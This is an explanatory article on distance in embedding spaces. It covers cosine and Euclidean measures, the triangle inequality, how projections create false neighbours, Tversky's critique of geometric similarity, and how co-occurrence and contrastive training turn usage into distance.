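# Distance and meaning in embedding spaces, and how projection makes distant items look close

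## What an embedding is and what closeness means

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a machine-learning model uses to represent an item, such as a word, a passage of text, an image or a customer. The term can also mean the model's whole mapping from items to vectors. It comes from mathematics, where an embedding maps one space into another. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in their textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, how the term's meaning shifted from the mapping to the resulting vectors. Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper and three fix a point in a room. Embedding models use hundreds or thousands of numbers per item. Nobody can draw such a space, but the same formulas for distance and angle apply. Much of the practical use of embeddings relies on treating items that lie close together as similar in meaning.

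The idea of representing a word's meaning as a point in space is older than embedding models. In 1957 the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues found that the emotional side of word meaning varies along three scales: how pleasant a word is, how intense an emotion it provokes, and how much control it conveys. Jurafsky and Martin give example scores of (8.0, 5.5, 7.4) for *courageous*, (7.7, 5.6, 6.5) for *music* and (2.5, 5.7, 3.6) for *heartbreak*. The straight-line distance from *courageous* is 0.95 to *music* and 6.7 to *heartbreak*. Few people would say that courage and music are nearly the same thing, but the two words are close here because the scales measure only feeling.

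A current model learns its scales in training instead of having people pick them. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's model turns text, images, audio or video into a vector. The model first cuts the input into small pieces (for text, mostly words and parts of words). A neural network gives each piece a vector that takes account of the other pieces. The model then averages these vectors and multiplies the average by a learned matrix to get 3,072 numbers. The network's settings come from training on pairs that belong together, such as a question and its answer. Training moves the vectors of matching items closer together and those of mismatched items further apart. A person usually can't interpret a single number in the result. Quanta Magazine's *How ‘Embeddings’ Encode What Words Mean — Sort Of* compares the coordinates to positions in interstellar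 space, from which a traveller can learn only how near other known points are.

### Search, clustering and pictures

A search system embeds every document in advance. When a query arrives, the system embeds it too and returns its nearest neighbours, the k documents at the smallest distance from it. Batitskaia (2026), in *A map of meaning*, tried this on a Russian-language reference for web developers, using the Russian for "lay out the cards in even rows and columns" as the query. A keyword search returned three articles, two of them about newspaper-style columns. The top result of the embedding search was the article she needed, on the `grid-template` command, although its title shares no word with the query. Newer models can also search scanned pages. *Nemotron 3.5 Embed and Rerank* (Oldridge, 2026) presents a family of models that embeds document images while keeping the vectors of an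 earlier text model, so owners of a text index can keep using it.

Clustering uses the same distances to sort a collection into groups. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's tool for studying how people use its AI assistant, Claude. Clio writes a short description of each conversation's topic, embeds the description, and groups the vectors by k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and shifts the centres until the groups stop changing. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the right broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. It also displays the clusters on a flat map that analysts can zoom into.

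Maps like that one are the third common use. OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*, a guide for developers, embeds 1,000 reviews of food sold on Amazon and draws them in two dimensions with t-SNE, a widely used method for such maps. The guide describes roughly three clusters in the picture, one of them mostly negative reviews. Elsewhere it runs k-means on the vectors themselves, set to produce four groups, and gets one about dog food, one of negative reviews and two of positive ones. Because the number of groups was chosen in advance, the mismatch doesn't prove that the picture is wrong, but someone counting clusters on the map would have reached a different number.

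### Three ways to measure closeness

A coordinate distance is any distance computed from the numbers in two vectors. The most familiar is Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. The dot product multiplies the coordinates pairwise and adds the products, so it is large when both vectors have large values in the same places. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is its Euclidean distance from the origin. It equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

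The vector (3, 4) has length 5, and (8, 6) has length 10. The last column shows the same calculations with the second vector halved to (4, 3).

| Measure | Calculation | Result | With (4, 3) instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dot product | 3×8 + 4×6 | 48 | 24 |
| Euclidean distance | √((3−8)² + (4−6)²) = √29 | 5.39 | 1.41 |
| Cosine similarity | 48 ÷ (5×10) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Halving the vector changes the first two measures but not the cosine, a difference that matters a good deal for words. Jurafsky and Martin build simple word vectors by counting how often *pie*, *data* and *computer* occur near a given word in Wikipedia. *Cherry* comes out as (442, 8, 2), *digital* as (5, 1683, 1670) and *information* as (5, 3982, 3325). By cosine, *digital* is almost identical to *information* (0.996) and nearly unrelated to *cherry* (0.018). Euclidean distance gives the opposite ranking, with *digital*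 2,833 from *information* but only 2,404 from *cherry*, because *information* has much higher counts, which make its vector long and put its tip far from the other two.

Many systems remove the question by rescaling every vector to length one. Cosine and Euclidean distance then always rank neighbours in the same order, and the proof takes one line. For any two vectors, the squared distance is the squared length of the first, plus the squared length of the second, minus twice their dot product. With both lengths equal to one, the dot product is the cosine, and so

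squared Euclidean distance = 1 + 1 − 2 × cosine = 2 × (1 − cosine).

Rescaled to length one, the pair from the table becomes (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). Their squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals 2 × (1 − 0.96). Distance always falls as cosine rises, so both measures rank items in the same order. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, concludes from this that the popular belief in cosine as the better measure for high-dimensional data is a myth. OpenAI supplies its vectors at length one, and according to its *Embeddings FAQ*, they keep that length even after a developer has shortened them to fewer dimensions. The two measures still give different values. Moving from a cosine of 0.96 to 0.98 halves one minus cosine but reduces the distance only from 0.28 to 0.20, so a cut-off chosen for one measure doesn't work for the other.

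### The rules of a metric

Everyday distance has properties that people rarely state because nothing in a room ever breaks them. Mathematicians call a distance a metric if it obeys four rules, which van Dongen and Enright (2012), in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*, set out as follows:

- No distance is negative.
- An item is at distance zero from itself and from nothing else.
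- The distance is the same in both directions.
- A detour is never shorter than the direct way. This is the triangle inequality: d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y) for any third item z.

Euclidean distance passes. "Cosine distance", the usual name for one minus cosine, fails the fourth rule. Take three vectors of length one in a plane, pointing at 0, 45 and 90 degrees. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.707, so each of the two short steps measures 0.293 and together they come to 0.586. The direct distance from 0 to 90 degrees is 1 − 0 = 1. Going through the middle vector saves over 40% of the trip. (If lengths vary, the second rule fails as well, since (1, 0) and (2, 0) are different points with a cosine of 1.)

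Other angles break the inequality too. One minus cosine grows slowly while the angle is small and then speeds up, so its values for two small angles add up to less than its value for the combined angle. Van Dongen and Enright prove that any measure with this kind of growth near zero breaks the inequality. Squared Euclidean distance does as well. Schubert gives the example of a number line, where the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The two measures fail for the same reason, since by the identity above, one minus cosine is half of a squared distance. Taking the square root restores the inequality, and so does using the angle itself, for which 45 plus 45 gives exactly 90.

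Search software can use the fourth rule, the triangle inequality, to avoid computing some distances. Suppose a query lies 10 units from a landmark, a group of stored items all lie within 2 units of that landmark, and the user wants only items within 5 units of the query. By the triangle inequality, every item in the group is at least 8 units from the query, so the program can skip them all without computing their distances. Schubert lists a dozen index structures that work this way and warns that they may miss results if the distance measure breaks the rule.

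Contrary to intuition, two items can both be close to a third without being close to each other. Karlgren and Kanerva (2021), in *Semantics in High-Dimensional Space*, give the example of *glass*, which is close to both *gin* and *silicate*, though gin and silicate have nothing notable to do with each other. If *glass* is 70 degrees from each of the other two, the triangle inequality allows *gin* and *silicate* to be up to 140 degrees apart.

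### Similarity and relatedness

So far "close" has described numbers. Applied to meaning, it covers at least two relations, similarity and relatedness. A car and a lorry are similar because both are vehicles with wheels, an engine and much the same purpose. A car and petrol are related because they occur together in life and in sentences, but one is a machine and the other a liquid. Semantic similarity, in the strict sense, is how alike two items are in meaning, as people judge it or a stated task defines it. By this measure, a car and petrol have low similarity.

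People can distinguish similarity from relatedness when asked to. *SimLex-999* (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) collected ratings of 999 word pairs from 500 native speakers of English. The instructions gave *cup* and *mug* as an example of synonyms, *alligator* and *crocodile* as very similar, and *car* and *tyre* as related but not similar. The researchers compared the ratings with an older experiment in which people wrote down the first word that a cue brought to mind. *Leave* and *enter* ranked 89th of the 999 pairs for this kind of association but 841st for similarity, while *attention* and *awareness* ranked 895th for association and 58th for similarity.

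Without such instructions, raters do not separate the relations. In WordSim-353, until then the most popular test set, *coffee* and *cup* had a higher similarity rating than *car* and *train*. When Hill and colleagues had 100 new people rate the same pairs under the stricter instructions, the average rating dropped from 5.91 to 4.07 on a ten-point scale. Models of that period also did much worse on the new test than on the old ones, and worst on strongly associated pairs, as one would expect of systems that learn from words occurring together.

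The relation an embedding should capture, and so which items should be close together, depends on the task. A thesaurus needs similarity, while a search engine mostly needs relatedness, because a good answer seldom resembles its question. OpenAI describes its vectors as a measure of "relatedness". Other tasks need other relations. Google's *Embeddings*, a page from a machine learning course, describes two hypothetical models, one that suggests dishes by time of day and another that sorts them into vegetarian and non-vegetarian. Cereal and breakfast sausage would probably be close together in the first and far apart in the second.

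### The screen

To look at an embedding, a person has to give up most of its coordinates. A projection is any rule that assigns each point a position in a space of fewer dimensions. That smaller space, usually a plane, is the screen, and the picture on it is the map. The simplest projections drop some coordinates and keep the others unchanged.

Three points are enough to show what can go wrong:

- A = (0, 0, 0)
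- B = (1, 0, 0)
- C = (0.1, 0, 5)

B is 1 unit from A. C is √(0.01 + 25), or about 5 units, from A. Suppose we drop the third coordinate, as in a photo taken from directly above. A lands at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0.1, 0). C now appears ten times closer to A than B does, though it is about five times farther away in the original space. We call C a false neighbour of A because it is close to A only in the projection. A viewer can't detect this from the screen, because the missing coordinate accounted for almost all of the distance between A and C.

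An everyday example on a Google page arranges foods by how much they resemble a sandwich, which puts apple strudel between hot dog and shawarma. Adding a second axis for how much each food is a dessert moves strudel well away from both. With the page's suggested coordinates, (0.5, 0.3) for strudel and (0.2, −0.5) for the hot dog, the distance between them grows from 0.3 on the first axis alone to 0.85 on the plane. Most published maps come from methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, which rearrange the points by more elaborate rules than dropping an axis but still have to fit many dimensions into two.

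A map of an embedding can mislead a viewer about meaning in two ways. First, closeness in the embedding itself may not reflect similar meaning. A model may place items together because they share a mood or a topic, or because nothing in its training pushed them apart. It also gives an exact figure for pairs that have no sensible relation, such as Karlgren and Kanerva's example of *dodecahedron* and *chilly*. Second, projecting the embedding onto a screen can make distant items look close, as it does with A and C. Perfecting either the embedding or the projection would not correct the errors introduced by the other.

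## Where human similarity breaks the rules of distance

Reading closeness as similarity of meaning assumes that similarity behaves like a distance. Psychologists made that assumption long before anyone trained an embedding. They asked people how alike pairs of things were, then looked for an arrangement of points, usually in very few dimensions, whose distances matched the answers. In *Features of Similarity*, Amos Tversky (1977) argued that this could not work in general. He thought that points in a space might suit colours and musical tones, but that lists of features better described faces, countries and personalities. He went through the rules of a metric one at a time to show where human judgements depart from them.

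### Testing the rules on people

A metric puts every item at distance zero from itself, so all items should be equally similar to themselves. But when people are asked whether two identical stimuli are "same" or "different", the share of correct answers varies from one stimulus to the next. In some recognition experiments, people mistake an object for another more often than they recognise it. If such answers measure similarity, the rule fails, though Tversky called it only "somewhat problematic".

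Tversky argued that similarity, unlike distance, can depend on the order of comparison. People say that a son resembles his father and seldom the reverse, which suggests that they prefer to compare the less prominent thing to the more prominent one. Tversky and Itamar Gati tested this with 21 pairs of countries, each with one more prominent member. Of 69 Israeli students asked to choose between two phrases, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. Ratings averaged 0.42 points higher when the less prominent country came first.

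In Tversky and Gati's *Studies of Similarity*, China's similarity to North Korea was rated 13.13, and North Korea's similarity to China about 14.2. Some pairs went the other way. Japan was rated more similar to the Philippines (12.37) than the Philippines to Japan (about 11.9).

This small effect also appears when people aren't asked about similarity, which suggests that it doesn't come only from the wording of the question. Tversky and Yoav Cohen showed 32 people two block letters in succession, each for about a thousandth of a second, and asked only whether they were identical. One letter, known in advance, served as the standard. In some pairs, one letter contained all the strokes of the other, as E contains F. For these pairs, people wrongly answered "same" in 17.1% of trials when the letter with more strokes was the standard and in 12.4% when the letter with fewer strokes was. An older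 experiment on Morse code, with 598 participants, shows a similar pattern. Of 555 pairs of signals of different lengths, people confused 336 more often when the shorter signal came first and 181 less often.

The argument against the triangle inequality relies more on examples. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because both are in the Caribbean, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia have little in common. Two short distances therefore seem to come with a very long third one. Ratings can't show whether the inequality holds, as Tversky acknowledged, because they have no true zero. If the three dissimilarities are 2, 3 and 9, the inequality fails, since 2 + 3 is less than 9. Adding 4 to each gives 6, 7 and 13, which satisfy it, although the order of the pairs and the gaps between them are unchanged.

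### Counting shared and unshared features

Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, treats each item as a set of features. Let f be a function that gives any set of features a weight, which is larger the more the features stand out. The similarity of item a to item b is then

S(a, b) = θ × f(features they share) − α × f(features only a has) − β × f(features only b has).

The numbers θ, α and β are never negative and depend on the task. Tversky derived this formula from five conditions on how people rank pairs. One condition is that a pair becomes more similar when it gains a shared feature or loses an unshared one. He reasoned that people judging how similar a is to b attend mainly to a, so α should be larger than β.

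Tversky and Gati use the example of a toy train and a real train. Suppose the two share three features (wheels, carriages and a track), while the toy has one that the real train lacks (it is small enough to hold) and the real train has four that the toy lacks (passengers, a driver, a timetable and great weight). Suppose also that each feature counts as 1, and that θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25.

| Comparison | Calculation | Similarity |
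| --- | --- | --- |
| Toy train to real train | 3 − 0.5×1 − 0.25×4 | 1.5 |
| Real train to toy train | 3 − 0.5×4 − 0.25×1 | 0.75 |
| Toy train to itself | 4 − 0 − 0 | 4 |
| Real train to itself | 7 − 0 − 0 | 7 |

The toy train is twice as similar to the real train as the real train is to the toy, and the two trains differ in how similar each is to itself. On this account, China corresponds to the real train, because the students knew many things about it that did not apply to North Korea.

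The weights can also change with the question. Tversky expected people to attend more to shared features when judging similarity and more to unshared ones when judging difference. He and Gati asked one group of 30 students which of two pairs of countries was more similar, and another group of 30 which was more different. When the choice was between West and East Germany and Ceylon and Nepal, 67% of the first group chose the two Germanys as more similar, and 70% of the second chose them as more different. A single distance can't produce both majorities, because the closer pair would have to be both more similar and less different.

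To test whether feature lists predict similarity, Tversky had 48 people rate the similarity of all 66 pairs of 12 vehicles. Another 40 people had 70 seconds per vehicle to list its features. The numbers of shared and unshared features together correlated with the ratings at 0.72. The correlation rose to 0.87 when he took account of how many people had mentioned each feature.

*On the similarity of features* argues, against the contrast model, that people pick out features by judging similarity in the first place. To list "wheels" for both a bicycle and a train, somebody must already have decided that the two kinds of wheel are alike. The model may therefore describe patterns in people's answers without explaining how they recognise likeness.

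The formula is also closer to vector geometry than the dispute suggests. If the weights of features simply add up, the weight of what only a has is the weight of all its features minus the weight of the shared ones. Substituting this for both items gives

S(a, b) = (θ + α + β) × f(shared) − α × f(all of a's) − β × f(all of b's).

The first term is the same in both directions, so the asymmetry comes only from the other two, each of which concerns a single item. Each item can be written as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per feature, and the number of features two items share is the dot product of their lists. With θ = 0 and α = β = 1, the formula gives the negative squared Euclidean distance between the lists. A symmetric measure plus one number for each item's prominence can therefore reproduce every asymmetry that this version of the contrast model allows.

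### Items with too many neighbours

In 1986 Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson asked how many items in a collection can have the same nearest neighbour. The most possible is two on a line, one on each side, and five in a plane. Suppose six points surround a centre in a plane. The six angles between successive points add up to 360 degrees, so at least one is 60 degrees or less. In the triangle formed by that pair and the centre, the side joining the pair can't be longer than both of the other sides. At least one of the two points is therefore no further from the other than from the centre, so the centre isn't its sole nearest neighbour. Five points at equal distances from the centre, spaced 72 degrees apart, are each closer to the centre than to one another.

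People's judgements can easily exceed that limit. Griffiths, Steyvers and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Topics in Semantic Representation*, recount Tversky and Hutchinson's example of the word *fruit*, which should be extremely similar to *apple*, *orange*, *banana* and every other kind. Tversky, Rinott and Newman, in *Nearest neighbor analysis of point processes*, measure such crowding by counting how many other items have each item as their nearest neighbour, then averaging the squares of these counts. If six items form three pairs of mutual neighbours, every count is 1, so the average is 1. If *fruit* is the nearest neighbour of five kinds of fruit, and *apple* is the nearest neighbour of *fruit*, the average is (25 + 1) ÷ 6, or about 4.3.

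The limit rises quickly with the number of dimensions (it is already 12 in three), so it hardly matters for an embedding with hundreds. But even there, no vector can point closely towards several unrelated words at once, whose vectors are at right angles to one another. A vector equally close to all of them has a cosine with each of at most one divided by the square root of the number of words. That maximum is 0.71 for two words, 0.5 for four and 0.1 for a hundred.

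Griffiths and colleagues looked for these constraints in word associations, the first words people think of when given a cue. They compared people's answers for 4,471 words with latent semantic analysis (LSA), an early embedding method that compresses a table of which words occur in which documents. In 86% of the 45,063 associated pairs, one word brought the other to mind at least ten times as often as the reverse. For example, *keg* makes people think of *beer*, but *beer* rarely makes them think of *keg*. Cosine can't represent this asymmetry because it has the same value in both directions. Much of the effect may have little to do with meaning, though, since the more common word was the more frequent answer in 79% of these lopsided pairs.

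The triangle inequality also affected LSA's results. People link *asteroid* with *belt* and *belt* with *buckle*, but hardly ever *asteroid* with *buckle*. In LSA, *buckle* ranked 41st of 4,470 words by closeness to *asteroid*, ahead of *tail*, *impact* and *shower*. Such false links were hard to find. More often, LSA placed an ambiguous word too far from its associates for the inequality to have any effect, which fits the limit of 0.71 on a word's similarity to both of two unrelated words. In those cases a link is missing, which a user looking for strange neighbours would not notice.

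The third mismatch was in how many cues each word answered. In people's answers, a few words came up for a great many cues, and words that answered ten times as many cues were about a hundred times rarer. When Griffiths and colleagues linked words whose LSA vectors were close, the numbers of neighbours followed a different pattern. The words with many neighbours in LSA were mostly not the ones that answered many cues (the correlation between the two counts was 0.10).

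The researchers recommended a rival method, a topic model. It gives each word a probability under each of 1,700 topics and measures association as the probability of one word given another. That probability can differ depending on which word is given, and *belt* can share one topic with *asteroid* and another with *buckle*. The topic model predicted people's most common answer for 16% of cues, compared with 12% for LSA, and its neighbour counts were much closer to the human ones.

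Better training did not remove the difficulty. Nematzadeh, Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating Vector-Space Models of Word Representation*, repeated the tests on Word2Vec and GloVe, two widely used models that learn one vector per word. The versions they tested included a Word2Vec model trained on 100 billion words of news. The vector models did better than the topic model at predicting how strong associations were overall. But when two links in a triple were strong, the third was never close to zero, as it often is in people's answers. The researchers also replaced cosine with a conditional probability,

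p(second word given first) = exp(dot product of the two) ÷ (sum of exp(dot product of the first with every word)).

This measure can differ between the two directions for a pair of words, but it still had the problem with triples. Simple counts of how often words occur near each other did not have that problem.

These results apply to models that give *belt* a single vector. Newer models such as Gemini Embedding 2 use the surrounding text, so "asteroid belt" and "belt buckle" can have unrelated vectors, which removes the conflict in that case. Cosine similarity is still symmetric no matter how a model computes its vectors.

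### What geometry can still explain

Roger Shepard, a pioneer of the geometric approach, published its best-known result in 1987. He studied generalisation, the tendency to respond to a new stimulus as one would to a familiar one. Shepard collected data on people and animals, with stimuli such as colours, tones and shapes. He found that generalisation falls roughly exponentially with distance in a suitable psychological space, so each further unit of distance reduces it by about the same proportion.

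His explanation starts from uncertainty. Suppose a berry of a certain size makes an animal ill. Berries of similar sizes are probably harmful too, but the animal doesn't know how wide the harmful range is or where it begins. If the range has length L and includes the first berry, the chance that it also includes one at distance x is 1 − x/L, or zero if x is larger than L. Let lengths of 1, 2 and 4 be equally likely:

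- At distance 1 the average chance is (0 + 0.5 + 0.75) ÷ 3 = 0.42.
- At distance 2 it is (0 + 0 + 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.17.
- At distance 3 it is (0 + 0 + 0.25) ÷ 3 = 0.08.

For each length L, the chance falls in a straight line as the distance x grows, but the average over all lengths drops steeply and then flattens. If L varies continuously, with probability proportional to L × e^(−L), the average is exactly e^(−x).

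Shepard's law also greatly weakens the Jamaica example. If similarity is e^(−distance), adding distances means multiplying similarities, so the triangle inequality only requires the third similarity to be at least the product of the other two. If Jamaica and Cuba had a similarity of 0.3, and Cuba and Russia did too, the similarity between Jamaica and Russia could be as low as 0.09. The law doesn't explain asymmetry or unequal self-similarity.

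The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors built a theory of concepts on similar spaces, which he called conceptual spaces. Unlike the dimensions of most embeddings, theirs are qualities that mean something to a person, such as hue, size or sweetness. A concept is a region without gaps or dents, so any colour between two reds is also red. In *Concept Formation in Dimensional Spaces*, Gärdenfors and Holmqvist compared four rules by which people might sort stimuli in such a space. Two rules use prototypes (typical examples), one uses the nearest known example, and one uses average distances.

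Other psychologists kept the distances and added terms to them. In 1978 Carol Krumhansl proposed that an item in a crowded part of the space seems less similar to others, because people have to make finer distinctions there. Suppose China is 3 units from North Korea and has a local density of 2, while North Korea has a density of 0. If we add half the density of the first country in the comparison and a quarter of the density of the second, the dissimilarity is 3 + 1 = 4 from China to North Korea and 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 in the other direction. An item's dissimilarity to itself also varies with its density. Later models gave each item its own bias, for example because a common word comes to mind more easily. By the algebra above, one number per item can produce the same asymmetry as Tversky's formula, so asymmetric judgements alone don't rule out an underlying space.

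Another solution is to give a word more than one position. *Low-Dimensional Manifold Distributional Semantic Models* (Athanasopoulou, Iosif and Potamianos, 2014) builds a small space around each of 8,752 nouns from its closest neighbours, so *green* could appear among the colours in one space and the plants in another. If two words share several spaces, the system uses their smallest distance, and if they share none, it assigns the maximum distance. The triangle inequality holds within each small space but no longer has to hold across them. The paper reports significantly better agreement with human ratings than earlier methods achieved.

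Tversky and Gati called their effects "relatively small" and thought a Euclidean map could still be a very useful description of complex data. They pointed out that surveyors successfully use plane geometry for short distances, but that this success is no evidence that the earth is flat.

### Alike in what respect

The effects of context are harder to correct by adding a number to each item. In one of Tversky's experiments, students in different groups chose the country most similar to Austria from a list of three. The groups' lists differed by only one country.

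| Third country | Sweden | Hungary | Third country's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Tversky explained the reversal by how people group the countries. With Poland on the list, they group Poland with Hungary and Austria with Sweden. With Norway in Poland's place, they group Sweden with Norway, the more obvious match, and Austria with Hungary. The features that define the groups then count for more in their similarity judgments.

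Some of the change probably occurred because Norway took votes from Sweden, as Poland did from Hungary. Poland and Hungary together had 51% in the first group, and Hungary alone had 60% in the second, so the shift between the two blocs was only 9 points. A rating experiment by Tversky and Gati avoids this problem because the pairs did not compete for votes. Students rated the similarity of neighbouring countries in lists that either covered one continent or mixed Europe and the Americas. Mixing raised the average rating by 0.57 on the 20-point scale, presumably because "European" is informative only when some of the countries are not European. Ratings rose for 11 of the 16 pairs and fell for 5.

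Similarity judgments vary most commonly because the question varies. Tversky gives the examples of asking how similar English and French are in sound, or a pear and an apple in taste. *Respects for similarity (1993)* argues that similarity is useful as an explanation only if one can specify the respects in which two things are similar, and that comparing them helps to determine those respects. A geometric model can allow for this by weighting each dimension according to the task.

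Suppose West and East Germany are 1 unit apart in culture and 9 in politics, while East Germany and the Soviet Union are 7 apart in culture and 1 in politics. Someone interested in culture would say East Germany is much closer to West Germany, and someone interested in politics would say it is much closer to the Soviet Union. Averaging the two dimensions gives distances of 5 and 4, so the pairs look almost equally close, which matches neither person's judgment. People who build a search system with fixed document vectors have to accept a mixture like this.

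## How training turns usage into distance

Training data usually record usage, such as which words people write side by side or which page answers which question. They seldom contain judgements of how alike two things are. Training turns these records into distances in two main ways. Word models such as Word2Vec and GloVe learn from co-occurrence, while most current text models learn by contrasting matching pairs with mismatched ones. Many errors in the resulting distances come from what each method rewards.

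### Counting neighbours

The first method relies on the idea that words with similar meanings keep similar company. Raw counts measure company poorly, because *the* appears near almost everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this. It compares how often a word and a neighbour occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI = log(count of the pair × total of all counts ÷ (total for the word × total for the neighbour)).

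The table shows invented counts for three words, with the PMI in brackets (using natural logarithms).

| Word | Near *the* | Near *water* | Near *orchestra* | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *hot* | 80 (0.00) | 18 (0.25) | 2 (−1.10) | 100 |
| *cold* | 76 (−0.05) | 22 (0.45) | 2 (−1.10) | 100 |
| *violin* | 84 (0.05) | 2 (−1.95) | 14 (0.85) | 100 |
| Total | 240 | 42 | 18 | 300 |

The PMI of *hot* and *water* is ln(18 × 300 ÷ (100 × 42)) = ln 1.29 = 0.25. *The* has the highest counts but a PMI near zero, because it is about equally common beside all three words. If each row of PMI values is used as a vector, *hot* is 0.21 from *cold* (cosine 0.99) and 2.9 from *violin* (cosine −0.59).

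In the table, *hot* and *cold* have nearly the same vector because both describe water, even though they are opposites. This error is typical. Antonyms usually apply to the same things, so they share contexts, and a count of contexts can't distinguish them from synonyms. People can tell the difference, as the SimLex-999 raters did when they gave *leave* and *enter* a low similarity, although one word readily brings the other to mind.

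### Recovering a space from text

A real table has many thousands of rows and columns, which training compresses to a few hundred numbers per word. Hashimoto, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2016), in *Word Embeddings as Metric Recovery in Semantic Spaces*, interpret this compression as the recovery of a hidden map. Their basic model gives every word a fixed position in a space of meaning. A writer moves from word to word, mostly in short steps, and the probability that word j follows word i is

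P(j after i) = exp(−d² ÷ σ²) ÷ Z,

where d is the distance between the two words, σ sets the typical length of a step, and Z is a number for word i that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

−log P(j after i) = d² ÷ σ² + log Z.

In a long enough text, the share of i's occurrences that are followed by j approaches this probability, so the distances can be calculated from the counts. Suppose three words lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and σ = 1. In 10,000 steps from the first word, the walk stays there about 7,214 times, moves to the second word about 2,654 times and to the third about 132 times. The negative logarithms of these shares are 0.33, 1.33 and 4.33. Subtracting log Z, which is 0.33, leaves the squared distances, 0, 1 and 4.

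*Word, graph and manifold embedding from Markov processes* (2015), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proves that GloVe, Word2Vec and a direct compression of the PMI table can all recover the positions if text is such a walk, though some of the proofs need further conditions. The paper also fits distances directly to the logarithms of the counts. This method scored 73.7% on a set of analogy questions from Google, compared with 73.3% for Word2Vec and 71.7% for GloVe. Given the series *body, arm, hand*, it continued with *fingers*.

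The proofs assume a space of meaning, so they can't show that one exists. The evidence for it comes from comparing word counts with human judgements. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022), a thesis that reviews the 2016 paper, reports that PMI statistics from several collections of text correlate with those judgements and approximately pass two tests of whether they fit a Euclidean space. Because the fit is only approximate, the asymmetric associations and violations of the triangle inequality described in the previous section may still occur. The general form of the model also adds a separate number for each word to the squared distance, which can absorb some asymmetry, much as a term for prominence does in Tversky's formula. The recovered distances describe usage, so if people often write *hot* near *cold*, the two words are close in this space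 regardless of their meanings.

### Pulling and pushing

Contrastive training starts from matching pairs, like those that Google used for Gemini Embedding 2. For a query q, the matching text p is the positive, and other texts, usually the ones that happen to be in the same batch of training data, are the negatives. The most common formula is the InfoNCE loss:

loss = −log( exp(s(q, p) ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(s(q, x) ÷ τ) over the positive and all negatives x ).

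Here s is the cosine similarity, and τ, the temperature, is a small positive number. The fraction is the positive's share of the total, and the loss is zero only if that share is 1. Each negative also has a share, and training pushes the query away from it with a force equal to that share divided by τ. Training pulls the query towards the positive with a force equal to all the pushes combined.

In this example, the query "The trial was stopped" has the vector (1, 0), and τ = 0.2. The positive is a paraphrase of the query, one negative contradicts it, and the other negative is unrelated to it.

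| Text | Vector | Cosine | exp(cosine ÷ 0.2) | Share | Cosine after one step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They halted the study (positive) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.60 | 20.1 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| The trial was not stopped | (0.8, −0.6) | 0.80 | 54.6 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Bananas contain potassium | (0, −1) | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.01 | −0.26 |

The loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.33. Its slope with respect to the query is the average of the three vectors, weighted by their shares, minus the positive, all divided by τ, which comes to (0.68, −5.17). A step of 0.05 times the slope in the opposite direction takes the query to (0.97, 0.26). The paraphrase is now closer than the contradiction, and the loss has fallen to 0.36. (In real training, the step changes the network's settings, so all four vectors move.)

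The contradiction pushes about 55 times as hard as the sentence about bananas. Without the contradiction in the batch, the positive's share would be 20.1 ÷ 21.1 = 0.95 and the loss only 0.05. Training would then barely move the query, even though it would still be closer to its contradiction than to its paraphrase. Text picked at random rarely contradicts the query, so a model can do well on most batches by recognising the topic.

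For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 × (1 − cosine). Substituting this into the InfoNCE formula turns its shares into the step probabilities of Hashimoto's walk, with σ² = 2τ. The shares in the table are the same as those in the example on the line. Contrastive training therefore also converts frequencies into distances, but it counts chosen pairs of texts instead of neighbouring words.

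The pairs used in training determine what kind of similarity the distances reflect. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that a model trained to bring paraphrases together may not place a question close to its long-form answer, because the two use very different words.

### Opposite meanings in nearly the same words

In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026) give an example of a negation error in SONAR, a model that embeds sentences in 1,024 dimensions. They took a 44-word sentence about grants and changed "may be available" to "may very well be available". The new sentence had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original. Changing the phrase to "may not be available" gave 0.98, so the contradiction was closer than the near-synonym. But the first edit adds two words and the second only one, so this one example can't separate the effect of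 meaning from the size of the edit. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) proposes a fairer test, which compares negations with harmless edits that change the same number of tokens, the pieces a model splits text into.

People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. In the test set used in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), a natural reversal and its original had about 72% of their combined vocabulary in common, while a full rewrite and its original had only about 6%. Across nine model configurations, the reversal moved the vector less than the rewrite in all 180 comparisons. When Frias held the overlap equal, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Under that condition, the two best configurations scored a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.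 The test had only ten pairs per condition, but it suggests that good embeddings register negation and that a change of wording moves them further.

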